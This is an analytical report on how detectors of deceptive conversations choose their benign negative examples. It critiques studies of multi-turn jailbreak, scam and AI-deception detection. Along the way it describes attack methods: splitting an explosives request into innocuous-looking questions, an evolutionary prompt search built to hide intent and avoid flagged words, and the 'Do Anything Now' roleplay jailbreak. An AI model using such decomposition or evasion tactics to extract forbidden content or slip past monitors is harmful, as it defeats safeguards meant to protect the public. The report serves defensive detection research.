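# Choosing Negative Examples for Detectors of Deceptive Conversations: Are Random Benign Dialogues Valid Controls?

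## What does a detector of deceptive conversations learn from its negative examples?

A detector of deceptive conversations is a program that reads a dialogue and returns a score, which should be high when one party is deceiving another and low otherwise. It could help chatbot operators catch users who split a forbidden request into pieces that each look harmless. It could also help people who chat with strangers online spot fraudsters, who may make small talk for weeks before mentioning money.

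Many detectors learn from conversations labeled "deceptive" (positive examples) or "non-deceptive" (negative examples). Training adjusts the detector until it scores the positive examples high and the negative examples low. Developers tend to work hard on the positive examples, but they often use a random sample of ordinary chats as the negative examples.

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) give a typical formal definition of a detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. A jailbreak is an attempt to make an AI model produce something its developer has forbidden. A conversation C is a sequence of turns, each with a speaker and a text. The detector estimates the probability p(C) that the whole conversation is a jailbreak, and raises an alarm when p(C) reaches a threshold τ. Some detectors recompute the score after every turn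 so that they can stop a conversation midway.

### Who deceives whom

Research on "deceptive conversations" covers three rather different situations, and a negative example means something different in each.

Kumar and Cummings (2026), in *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*, study sets of five questions that could each come from a chemistry student but together elicit what a bomb-maker needs. Such a set is deceptive because it has coordinated intent, meaning that its turns jointly serve a single purpose the user hides from the AI. A negative example is a conversation without such a purpose. Published labels do not always match this definition. Hu and colleagues label a training conversation a jailbreak only if the assistant produced harmful content under manipulation, so a conversation in which the model refuses a manipulative user to the end is labeled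 safe.

One person may deceive another, as in scams. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) tests a detector on 83 real romance frauds with a median length of 469 turns, and on a second collection covering eight types of scam. Labels are more reliable here than in the other two situations. The real scams in the second collection come from scam reports, anti-fraud archives and similar public sources, so somebody had already recognised the fraud.

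An AI may also mislead its user. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. They argue that testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label deceptive or honest, which researchers currently lack because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. A model that lies when told to play a liar may only be following the instruction. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, avoids this problem by leaving intent out of its definition. It counts a conversation as deceptive if the AI misrepresents something and correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. A negative example is then a conversation without material misrepresentation, whatever the AI intended.

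### Three jobs for one pile

Negative examples do three jobs: they train the boundary between the classes, they help to set the threshold, and they measure false alarms.

A detector learns from negative examples which conversations it should not flag. Hu and colleagues train theirs with about 50,000 safe conversations. Some are ordinary chats from public collections, included to familiarize the detector with normal dialogue. Others are benign conversations structured like attacks, such as very long ones or ones with steadily more complex questions, included to reduce false alarms on legitimate users.

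The threshold is a separate choice, and a developer can make it without negative examples. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets its threshold from recorded attacks alone. Suppose the developer wants to stop 90% of attacks in time and has 99 recorded ones. The method picks the most lenient threshold that stops at least 90 of the 99 in time. The system will then stop a new attack from the same source in time with probability at least 90%. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a system that halts every conversation immediately also satisfies this guarantee. The developer therefore still needs benign conversations to measure how often the system halts harmless ones.

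The drawback is false alarms. Adnan and colleagues report the following counts for their collection of 278 conversations, and all the standard measures can be calculated from a table of this kind.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam | 126 | 2 | 128 |
| Not a scam | 4 | 146 | 150 |

- **Recall** is the share of deceptive conversations that the detector flags: 126/128, or 98.4%.
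- The **false positive rate** is the share of non-deceptive conversations that it flags: 4/150, or 2.7%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that really are deceptive: 126/130, or 96.9%.
- The **threshold** is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Lowering it can only move conversations from the right-hand column to the left, so recall and the false positive rate rise together or stay put.
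- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It normally requires the underlying scores, but if the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", the table gives (0.984 + 0.973)/2, or about 0.98.
- The **base rate** is the share of all conversations in real use that are deceptive. In the table 46% of conversations are scams. In an ordinary inbox the figure is presumably far lower.

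Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If one conversation in a thousand is a scam, then out of 100,000 conversations the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 scams and flag about 2,660 innocent ones. Precision falls from 97% to under 4%, even though the detector and its two error rates are unchanged.

At that base rate, the detector's usefulness depends almost entirely on its false positive rate, which depends on which benign conversations make up the bottom row. Of those 150 conversations, 135 came from public collections of general dialogue. Adnan and colleagues therefore wrote 76 more that open the way a scam might, for instance with a message to a wrong number or a genuine fraud alert from a bank, and then resolve innocently. The detector flagged 5 of them, or 6.6%. A higher rate on these conversations is what one would expect, but the gap could be partly chance, because the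 samples are small and the confidence intervals overlap (1.0 to 6.7% for the original 150, 2.8 to 14.5% for the 76).

The right figure depends on how the detector will be used. Most people's messages are not scam-like, so 6.6% would probably overstate the alarms in general traffic. For someone deciding whether to trust the detector on messages from strangers, 2.7% looks too low. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, explicitly uses separate data for separate purposes. It calibrates on 2,000 conversations of realistic traffic. It uses another 183 benign chats, which a language model wrote on subjects like cooking and travel, only to show how far clean synthetic data overstates performance.

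A representative sample of everyday conversations is good for estimating how often a detector will raise false alarms in everyday use. It may be less suitable for training, because it may contain very few conversations near the boundary between deceptive and benign that the detector has to learn.

### Any difference between the piles is evidence

There is a mathematical reason to worry about the training pile in particular. Suppose it holds equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and write p(x | positive) for the probability of drawing conversation x from the positive pile and p(x | negative) for the same with the negative pile. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x came from the positive pile is

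p(x | positive) / [ p(x | positive) + p(x | negative) ].

Divide this by the probability that x came from the negative pile and the denominators cancel. Taking logarithms gives the score of an ideal classifier:

score(x) = log [ p(x | positive) / p(x | negative) ].

*Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) builds a statistical method on this fact. If there are ν negative examples for each positive one, instead of equal numbers, every conversation's score drops by log ν and the ranking stays the same.

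The formula compares two sets of examples, and anything more common in one set than in the other moves the score, whether or not it relates to deception. Particle physicists use the same result deliberately. *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) trains a classifier on events from two simulation programs to learn how their outputs differ, and also notes that a real network trained on finite data only approximates the ideal score. Every difference between the sources is a finding for the physicists, but someone building a deception detector wants only the difference due to deception.

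The unwanted ones can be separated out on paper. Let c stand for properties such as topic, length and style, and d for everything else about the conversation, including any signs of deceit. Then

score(x) = log [ p(c | positive) / p(c | negative) ] + log [ p(d | c, positive) / p(d | c, negative) ].

The first term depends on how the positive and negative examples were collected. A confound is a property that makes this term nonzero but isn't part of the deception, and it becomes a shortcut if the detector learns to rely on it.

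Suppose a dataset contains 100 deceptive chats that each stay on one theme, because the deceiver has a single goal, and 100 benign chats that each cover three or more topics. On this dataset, the rule "flag any chat with a single topic" has a recall of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and an AUC of 1. But the rule would also flag a beekeeper who asks a chatbot ten questions in a row about mites, and it would miss any deceiver who changes the subject partway through.

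A larger random sample would help somewhat, because it would include some ordinary chats that stay on one theme, which would teach the detector that such chats can be benign. If 20% of ordinary chats do this, staying on one theme is five times as common among the deceptive chats as among the benign ones, and it adds log 5, or about 1.6, to the score. More random chats would only make the estimate of that number more precise. If the developer instead replaces the wandering chats with 100 benign chats that each keep to one theme, the ratio becomes 1 and staying on one theme adds 0 to the score. The topic rule then flags all 200 conversations, its AUC is 0.5, and the detector has to rely on other features.

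The topic cue is good evidence if real deceivers keep to one theme and real innocent users mostly do not. I think that justifies a detector's use of the cue, but only if its positive and negative examples differ in the same way that deceptive and innocent conversations differ in actual use. When researchers generate the positive examples for a study and download the negative ones, nobody has checked whether they do.

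Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggest that if the comparison data differ too much from the data of interest, telling them apart may be so easy that the system learns little about the data's structure. They regard this intuition as partly justified by their theory. They also observe that the method can infer nothing about regions with no comparison samples. In the made-up example, the single-theme chats are such a region because no negative example has a single theme. Gutmann and Hyvärinen were estimating a probability distribution by comparing data with artificial noise, so applying their observations to chats is an analogy, but the difficulty looks the same.

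Real collections have milder versions of the problem. In the scam data of Adnan and colleagues, the median scam has 14 turns and the median benign chat has 8. By their counts, a rule that flagged every conversation longer than eight turns would catch 101 of the 128 scams and wrongly flag 56 of the 150 benign chats. Their own detector does not seem to rely on length. It was not trained on these conversations, and among those of eight turns or fewer it still caught 96.3% of scams with a false positive rate of 3.2%. A classifier trained on the same collection would have had length available as a cue.

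Some detectors also appear to have learned the wrong difference. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies probes for detecting deception by AI systems. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input rather than its text. Earlier probes sometimes flagged completely honest responses. The paper cites a 2024 analysis by Levy, which concluded that one family of these probes was better described as separating fact retrieval from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. Such a probe can do well on a test where the honest answers are all plain facts, but it would also flag a model that was writing fiction with no intent to deceive.

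### Random, matched and adversarial negatives

Developers can use three broad kinds of negative examples. A random benign dialogue is an ordinary conversation drawn from a chat collection and labelled non-deceptive without individual checking. Kumar and Cummings obtained most of their negative examples this way. A matched negative is a non-deceptive conversation that shares properties such as topic, length, style or author with the positive examples. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), for example, each of 600 attacks has a benign partner with the same actor and topic but a different intent. An adversarial negative, or hard negative, is a non-deceptive conversation chosen because it resembles an attack or has already fooled a detector, such as the attack-shaped benign chats of Hu and colleagues.

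## Why are ordinary conversations sampled as non-deceptive examples?

Kumar and Cummings spent most of their effort on deceptive examples and ended up with 60 deceptive question sets but only ten innocent ones, so they took another 139 innocent sets from a general dialogue collection. They also state the assumption behind the labels.

### Making the deceptive examples

Each deceptive set has five questions that together help with one forbidden task involving explosives. Mistral-7B, a small language model, wrote the questions and was instructed to avoid certain telltale words.

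Kumar and Cummings found those instructions with an evolutionary search. They began with eight prompt templates, each with instructions to cover the knowledge the task requires and to hide the purpose. In each of ten rounds, a language model reworded parts of the templates, Mistral-7B wrote question sets from the new versions, and a program scored the sets and kept the best templates.

The main score rewards sets that are more revealing together than apart. It uses an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Write S(a, b) for the similarity of two texts under this model. For a question set Q and a task T, the score is

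D(Q, T) = S(Q, T) / [average of S(q, T) over the five questions q].

If the five questions have a similarity of 0.6 to the task when read as one text but average 0.4 individually, D is 1.5. A second score tests whether S(Q, T) exceeds 0.5, because otherwise the search could raise D by using questions too vague to have a clear subject.

The search and the detector both use the same embedding model, MiniLM. The search therefore favored sets with a particular arrangement in MiniLM's space, and the detector then looked for an arrangement in that space. This may make the sets easier to detect than questions from a human with the same aim. The shared model is unlikely to fully explain why the sets are detectable, since 19 of the 60 came from a template that had not yet evolved.

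Another 22 sets came from the best template after five rounds, and 19 came from the best after ten. Of the 60 sets Mistral-7B wrote, 13 (21.7%) contained banned words. Eleven of those 13 came from the five-round template, making up half of its output. Kumar and Cummings report an error rate of 18.6% because they divide by 70, which includes the ten sets they wrote by hand.

### What the 52 raters judged

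Fifty-two adults without specialized technical knowledge rated the questions. Each first read 100 single questions and rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely the author was to be deceptively seeking dangerous information. Each then rated all 70 complete sets, 60 deceptive and 10 innocent, in the same way. The raters also judged whether each set would yield enough information for a dangerous act, but these ratings correlated so closely with the deception ratings (0.98) that Kumar and Cummings analyzed only the deception ratings.

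Seeing the questions together raised people's suspicion by an average of 0.64 points for the unevolved template, 0.71 after five rounds of search and 0.43 after ten. The five-round sets also got the highest ratings overall, so the last five rounds made the examples less convincing.

The ratings were moderate, averaging 4.23 for the 47 sets that obeyed the word ban, barely above the middle of the scale, and 5.22 for the 13 that broke it. The label "deceptive" therefore reflects what Mistral-7B was told to write more than what the raters concluded. That seems reasonable for this purpose, since a good covert attack should leave a lay reader unsure.

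Kumar and Cummings also tried GPT-4o as a substitute for the human raters. Its scores clustered toward the center and varied much less than the raters' scores, and the two distributions differed significantly. They conclude that replacing people with a model loses significant information when the task calls for subjective judgment. This finding is relevant to developers who want to label thousands of conversations cheaply.

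The raters never saw the 139 sampled sets. All the human evidence about innocent questions comes from the ten handwritten ones.

### Where the other 139 came from

The 139 sets come from a collection published by the data company Scale AI. Kumar and Cummings sampled conversations with at least five turns and labeled the resulting sets non-deceptive. They justify the label by assuming that "random combinations of standard conversational questions would not exhibit coordinated deceptive intent". They do not report checking individual sets.

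The description of the sampling suggests that each set of questions comes from a single conversation, although the phrase "random combinations" could mean that a set mixes questions from several. This matters because questions from one conversation are much more likely to serve a common purpose than questions from five unrelated ones.

One of their three reasons for using this source is balance. With 60 deceptive sets and ten innocent ones, a detector could score well by calling everything deceptive. The additional sets reversed the imbalance, to 149 innocent and 60 deceptive, so the detector still needed a training method suited to unequal classes.

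They also wanted a wide range of topics and questioning styles, which ten handwritten sets cannot cover. The sampled sets probably do cover it, but because all 60 deceptive sets are on one subject, the variety also lets a detector use topic to tell deceptive sets from non-deceptive ones.

The remaining reason is that Kumar and Cummings wanted controls that sound like authentic conversation instead of something artificially constructed. Their source, *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), is a strange choice for this purpose. The collection tests whether chatbots can keep track of a conversation, for example by obeying an instruction from the first turn throughout. One language model planned each dialogue, and a second played the user and tried to lead a third into a mistake. Human annotators then reviewed the drafts, and edited or discarded any that seemed unnatural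 or that fewer than three of six leading models failed. Scale AI calls the collection "inevitably biased against" those six models on its project page.

So a language model following a plan wrote the "authentic" questions, and human editors then made them more natural. The result may still be closer to real conversation than ten sets written for an experiment. But the simulated user had an undisclosed, though harmless, goal that its turns jointly served, which is a problem for the assumption about coordinated intent.

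The collection is also small, with 273 conversations averaging five turns, and 139 is about half of them. Kumar and Cummings may have used every conversation that was long enough, in which case there was little random selection.

### The detector

The detector uses only the questions, not the answers. MiniLM turns each question into 384 numbers, and a program reduces the five lists to seven features. Three geometric features measure how widely the questions surround a target topic, how equal their distances from it are, and how nearly they fall on a straight line. The other four are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the similarities between pairs of questions. Kumar and Cummings chose these features so that people could understand what triggers an alarm. They expect the approach to work for "any conversation around a particular theme", so it may detect a theme rather than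 deceit.

A small neural network turns the seven features into a score. It has hidden layers of 16 and 12 units, with 345 adjustable parameters in total. Kumar and Cummings trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the remaining 30%. Judging by the test counts, they used 42 deceptive and 104 innocent sets for training, and 18 deceptive and 45 innocent sets for testing. At this stage they put back the 13 sets with forbidden words, reasoning that a question set that names a prohibited thing still shows the intent. About four of the 18 deceptive test sets therefore probably contain a word that a simple filter would catch.

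To handle the unequal classes they used focal loss, a penalty that concentrates training on difficult examples. If the network gives probability p to the correct label, the penalty is

L = −(1 − p)⁴ log p.

This penalty is about 0.043 at p = 0.5 and about 0.00001 at p = 0.9, roughly 4,100 times smaller. The ordinary penalty, −log p, would shrink by a factor of only 6.6. Once the network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, that example has almost no further influence on training. Chats on miscellaneous subjects are probably easy to tell from questions about explosives, so training may have depended on far fewer than 104 negative examples.

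Training stopped according to the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Kumar and Cummings don't mention using separate data to choose the stopping point. If they used the test data, the results below are somewhat inflated.

### Results on 63 question sets

The detector caught 16 of the 18 deceptive test sets and wrongly flagged 4 of the 45 controls. Kumar and Cummings then repeated the test with reworded questions, with only the first three questions of each set, and with both changes together. The intervals in the table are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard measure of uncertainty for proportions from small samples, calculated here from their counts.

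| Test | Deceptive sets caught | 95% interval | Controls flagged | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 67.2–96.9% | 4 of 45 (8.9%) | 3.5–20.7% |
| Reworded | 14 of 18 (77.8%) | 54.8–91.0% | 5 of 45 (11.1%) | 4.8–23.5% |
| Three questions | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 67.2–96.9% | 9 of 45 (20.0%) | 10.9–33.8% |
| Reworded, three questions | 18 of 18 (100%) | 82.4–100% | 6 of 45 (13.3%) | 6.3–26.2% |

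Some of these figures differ from the text of the study, which contains several errors. For the original test, the text gives 91% accuracy on deceptive sets and 89% on controls, but the counts show the reverse. The same swap occurs in both three-question tests. For the reworded test, the text gives an F1 of 0.864, while the counts give 0.757. The text also mentions 346 question sets, although 60, 10 and 139 add up to 209. The counts are more reliable because they are consistent with one another and with a 70/30 split of 209 sets.

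The abstract describes recall as consistently high, at 0.89, across the original, reworded and shortened tests, but recall calculated from the counts was 0.78 on the reworded questions.

The rewording was mild because the language model reordered the words but had to keep at least 80% of them. The test therefore measures how well the detector works on altered syntax, but provides little evidence about deceivers who use a different vocabulary. Even so, the detector missed four sets instead of two, although with samples this small the difference could easily be chance.

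Shortening the sets to three questions hurt the detector more clearly. With less information, it still caught 16 of the 18 deceptive sets but wrongly flagged nine controls instead of four. This matters for stopping attacks early, when the detector has only a few questions to judge.

Kumar and Cummings intended the combined test as a lower bound on performance, yet it has the highest recall of the four tests. It is hard to see why shortening the reworded question sets would help. If the rewording and combined tests use the same 18 sets, then in the combined test, which also removes two questions, the detector caught all four sets it had missed after rewording alone. Four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight, so noise is the most likely explanation.

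The false positive rate is measured almost entirely on the sampled sets. Ten of the 149 innocent sets were handwritten, so a random split would put about three of them among the 45 controls, and the other 42 would come from Scale AI. The controls come from the same sources in all four tests.

Kumar and Cummings acknowledge that their deceptive dataset is small and needed negative examples from elsewhere, that they built the deceptive examples themselves instead of collecting real ones, and that other types of conversation may require adaptation. They say larger human-rated datasets would help. They do not list the assumption about the 139 sets as a limitation.

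### The same choice elsewhere

Other detectors also use general chat collections, often on a much larger scale. Hu and colleagues test their jailbreak detector on 8,182 safe conversations, of which 6,665 (81%) come from four general collections: UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2. Their own table lists UltraChat, the largest source, as synthetic, although they describe their sources as real-world dialogue. Here too, "real" includes some machine-written text.

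*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tests a scoring rule for detecting attacks that unfold over several turns. The rule searches each user message for suspicious phrases and adds up the evidence, so it needs no training examples, but measuring its false alarms requires innocent conversations. Corll took 10,000 from WildChat, a public collection of 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The only requirements were at least three user turns and no turn marked toxic. Corll constructed 579 of the 588 attacks artificially, using sentences from a collection of single adversarial prompts, because no public dataset of multi-turn attacks of this kind existed.

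The main practical argument for random sampling is that innocent chats are plentiful and attacks are scarce. Zhang and colleagues observe that a chatbot developer gets benign conversations through normal use, while malicious ones require deliberate effort and knowledge of attack techniques. They take benign conversations from WildChat for one of their tests. Their method also shows that ordinary chats can be useful without any attacks for comparison. It measures how far each new turn lies from its five nearest neighbors in a reference set of benign turns, and treats distant turns as more suspicious. Adding this measure to existing jailbreak classifiers reduced the number of harmless conversations the system halted.

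Sampling many conversations makes estimates of the false positive rate much more precise. Corll's rule flagged 121 of the 10,000 WildChat conversations, a false positive rate of 1.2% with an interval from 1.0 to 1.4%. For Kumar and Cummings, with 45 controls, the interval is 3.5 to 20.7%. The larger sample removes most of the chance error but doesn't correct errors in the labels.

Large samples of real chats also contain things a developer would not think to write. Corll built 66 benign conversations by hand or from existing prompts, and the rule flagged none of them. This is mostly because the sample was small. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, a sample of 66 would produce no false alarms about 45% of the time. But the false alarms in WildChat included roleplay in which users told the chatbot to stay in character, and legitimate discussions of what AI can do. The six innocent chats Corll wrote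 about programming, cooking and general knowledge would not reveal that the detector can flag roleplay.

The other consideration is the cost of human raters. Kumar and Cummings paid 52 raters $30 each to rate 70 sets, a total of $1,560, or about $22 a set. At that rate, including the other 139 sets would have cost about $3,100 more, and it would have more than doubled the length of the survey. Rating the 50,287 safe conversations in Hu and colleagues' training data would cost more than $1 million.

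Checking need not take much work. Adnan and colleagues also drew most of their benign conversations from public collections, but they reviewed each one by hand before including it. A second annotator independently labeled 16 of them and agreed each time. The 139 sets from Scale AI contain 695 questions, which one person could read in an afternoon.

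## What must be true for a random dialogue to count as non-deceptive?

Anyone reading those 695 questions would first have to decide what disqualifies a set. Kumar and Cummings assume that random ordinary questions carry no coordinated deceptive intent, and this assumption combines several claims. Ordinary conversations must lack a coordinated purpose, or at least a deceptive one. At most a few of the sampled conversations can be exceptions. The difference between an innocent and a deceptive purpose must also show in the text, because the detector receives only the text.

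### Ordinary conversations are often coordinated

Ordinary conversations can be coordinated, so the claim that they lack coordination is false if taken literally. A student planning a chemistry project might ask a chatbot about reactions, then equipment, then safety rules, all for the same project. A nurse checking doses for a patient on several drugs may ask ten questions that only make sense together. Neither is likely to state a purpose at the start. Unlike a bomb-maker, the nurse has no reason to hide the purpose and would presumably explain it if asked. So a valid negative example must lack a deceptive purpose, and a detector that has learned only to detect coordination will flag the nurse.

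A developer could guarantee that the five questions are not coordinated by taking each from a different conversation. If 1% of the source conversations are deceptive, about 4.9% of the mixed sets would contain at least one question from a deceptive conversation, but only one set in ten billion would contain five. Even in that set, the questions would probably come from unrelated schemes.

The label would almost certainly be right, but the set would be a poor control. Few real users change the subject with every message, so a detector could do well on mixed sets just by checking whether the questions are related. Questions from a single conversation are a fairer comparison, but their label depends on the user's actual intent.

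Coordination also involves order, which Kumar and Cummings's detector cannot use. Their raters saw each set of questions either in the order the language model wrote them or in a random order. Ratings differed significantly between the two orders for the sets from the unevolved template and the sets from five rounds of search. The detector's seven features stay the same when the questions are reordered, so it can detect that questions belong together but not that they build toward something.

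### What a few hidden deceivers do to the false positive rate

Suppose a share c of the conversations labeled non-deceptive are in fact deceptive. This share is the contamination. Let f be the detector's true false positive rate and r its recall on the hidden deceptive conversations. Of N sampled conversations, (1 − c)N are innocent and the detector flags a share f of them. The other cN are deceptive and it flags a share r. The evaluation counts every one of these alarms as false, so the measured false positive rate is

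m = (1 − c) f + c r.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) derive this formula, along with corrections for other measures, in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. With c = 1%, f = 1% and r = 90%, the measured rate is 0.99% + 0.90% = 1.89%, nearly double the true rate. The table keeps contamination and recall at these values and varies the true rate.

| True false positive rate | Measured rate | Share of "false" alarms that are correct |
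| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 90% |

If 1% of the dialogues labeled benign are actually deceptive, they hardly change the measured false positive rate of a detector that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in ten, but they account for nearly all of it if the detector wrongly flags only one in a thousand. Detectors for real traffic need a false positive rate near the lower figure because deceptive conversations are rare in that traffic.

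Kumar and Cummings measured a rate of 8.9% on 45 controls, so contamination is probably a minor issue for that figure. The corpus they sampled also makes it unlikely, since its users were simulated. It could matter much more for Corll, whose rule flagged 1.21% of 10,000 WildChat conversations. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

f = (m − c r) / (1 − c).

Corll's recall on constructed attacks was 90.8%. If 1% of the WildChat sample consisted of similar attacks, the true false positive rate would be about 0.3%, and three quarters of the alarms counted as false would be correct. If the rule catches hidden attacks as often as constructed ones, the contamination c can be at most 1.21/90.8, or 1.3%, because f can't be negative.

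Contamination inflates the measured false positive rate only if the detector can recognize the contaminating conversations, and it may not be able to. Corll also tried the rule on two collections of attacks that use deliberately innocuous language, and it caught none of them. If the contaminating conversations were hidden attacks of that kind, r would be zero and the measured rate would be slightly too low.

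AUC is less sensitive. The correction from Jain and colleagues is

true AUC = (measured AUC − c/2) / (1 − c),

so with 1% contamination a measured AUC of 0.980 becomes 0.985. A developer who reports only AUC might reasonably ignore contamination at this level, but would have to consider it again when choosing a threshold.

How much labeling mistakes harm training depends on the method. The focal loss from the previous section gives most weight to examples that the network gets wrong, such as a deceptive conversation labeled non-deceptive. If the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 1.5, roughly 143,000 times the penalty for an easy example at 0.9. Under the ordinary logarithmic penalty, the ratio would be 22. A developer who combines focal loss with unchecked chats from real users may therefore be training largely on the labeling mistakes.

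### Misuse in public chat collections

The size of c depends on the source. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,039,785 conversations in the collection that Corll sampled, more than the 838,000 that Corll reports. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a free website where visitors could chat with the models and compare them. Both teams ran automatic classifiers for harmful content on the messages. This report calculates the percentages for jailbreak prompts and for individual models from the papers' counts.

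| Collection | What the researchers counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | User messages flagged by at least one of two classifiers | 10.5% |
| WildChat | User messages flagged by both | 3.7% |
| WildChat | Conversations with one of seven well-known jailbreak prompts | at most 0.95% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with any flagged message | 5.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, GPT-3.5-Turbo only | Conversations with a flagged user message | 2.3% |
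| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna-33B only | Conversations with a flagged user message | 22.8% |

None of these figures is an estimate of c. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual, and a person who openly asks for erotica is not hiding a purpose. Covert questioning uses messages that each look harmless, so a classifier that judges one message at a time will tend to pass them. The rate of deception could therefore be well above or well below the rate of toxicity.

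The figures are also only rough counts of open misuse. When Zhao and colleagues read messages that only one classifier had flagged, most were toxic, so each classifier misses many that the other catches. A classifier can also flag some messages in a conversation and miss others. An expert using *JailbreakHunter* (2024), a tool for finding jailbreaks in large chat collections, found a GPT-4 conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M where the classifier flagged the user's second message. It also flagged the model's replies from the sixth turn on, but not the user's message in the sixth turn.

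The rate for Vicuna-33B is ten times that for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so a sample's contamination may depend heavily on which models it includes. Repeated prompts may explain part of the gap. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk, and its counts of flagged conversations include duplicates. In WildChat, only 211 users submitted the most common jailbreak prompt, 3,903 times in total.

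Neither collection represents ordinary chatbot use very well. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users dominate WildChat, though it still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind. Rates from these collections may not hold for a developer's private traffic.

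Corll's filter, which excluded conversations with any toxic message, removes much of the open misuse but may miss other attacks. WildChat users entered the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which tells a chatbot to play a character without restrictions, 2,337 times. A classifier flagged replies to only 16% of those attempts. Many of the rest could have passed Corll's filter, unless the prompt itself was toxic enough to trigger it. Corll considers the 121 alarms innocent, and most may be. But some involve roleplay, which this jailbreak also uses, so someone would have to read all 121 to be sure.

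### Treating the sample as unlabeled

A developer can also treat the random chats as unlabeled instead of negative. *VLMGuard* (2024), a method for detecting malicious prompts to models that read images and text, treats user prompts as a mixture of mostly benign prompts and a small share of malicious ones. Learning from known positives plus such a mixture is called positive-unlabeled learning.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain when this works. Imagine a stream of conversations in which somebody has labeled some of the deceptive ones and nothing else. Their main assumption is that the labeled examples are a random sample of all the deceptive ones. Every deceptive conversation then has the same probability k of carrying a label, whatever its content. An innocent conversation never carries one, so

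p(labeled | x) = k × p(deceptive | x),

and therefore

p(deceptive | x) = p(labeled | x) / k.

A developer can train an ordinary classifier to separate labeled from unlabeled conversations and divide its output by k. If k is 0.2, a conversation with an output of 0.15 has a 75% chance of being deceptive. To estimate k, the developer averages the classifier's output over held-out labeled examples. This works because an example certain to be deceptive should get an output of k. In a simulation where the true k was 0.2, Elkan and Noto obtained 0.193 from 20 such examples.

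Dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Under this assumption, a developer who treats random chats as negatives still gets the right ranking, given enough data and a good classifier. Only the probabilities and the threshold need correcting, which is a substantial point in favor of random negatives.

One obstacle for detectors of deceptive conversations is that researchers usually collect the attacks and the chats separately, instead of labeling part of a single stream. Elkan and Noto point out that the share of positives in the population cannot then be determined from the data. Their test on protein records had this structure, with 2,453 known members of a class and 4,906 unlabeled records. Background knowledge suggested that about 10% of the unlabeled records belonged to the class. They knew the actual number, 348 or 7.1%, because they had previously identified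 those records by hand. For chats, too, finding c requires either manual checking or further assumptions.

The more serious obstacle is that constructed attacks are not a random sample of real ones. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) observes that even in ordinary datasets, the labeled positives may be the ones that were easiest to obtain or most obvious. The attacks discussed so far are even less random. Mistral-7B wrote all 60 of Kumar and Cummings's deceptive sets about one subject, and Corll assembled nearly all of his attacks from sentences in existing adversarial prompts. Real attacks also change, so even a random sample of last year's would differ from this year's. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tracks how particular jailbreak prompts rise and fall in popularity.

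Suppose a stream contains 100 conversations by would-be bomb-makers and 100 by fraudsters, all easy to distinguish from innocent chats. The developer has labeled 50 of the bomb-makers' conversations and none of the fraudsters'. A good classifier outputs 0.5 for the bomb-makers' conversations and 0 for the fraudsters'. The estimate of k uses only labeled examples, so it is 0.5. After the correction, the bomb-makers' conversations correctly get a probability of 1, but the fraudsters' still get 0, because leaving them unlabeled effectively trained the detector to classify fraud as innocent. The method therefore estimates that the stream contains 100 deceptive conversations instead of 200.

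Bekker and colleagues model how examples come to be labeled, and report that this improves classifiers even when the labeling process is unknown. Their method could help if the developer had labeled a few fraudsters, but without any, it has no labeled examples to reweight.

### Identical words, opposite purposes

Even a developer who read every sampled conversation could not be certain of the labels, because people with opposite purposes can write the same words. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of how users react to refusals, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) created 45 requests that could have either an innocent or a malicious motivation. In one, the user asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. The innocent user is compiling a coffee-table book, and the malicious user wants jokes that can be turned against a particular group. The team kept a pair only if at least five of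 six annotators agreed on the motivations. The annotators could read those motivations, but the detector receives only the request.

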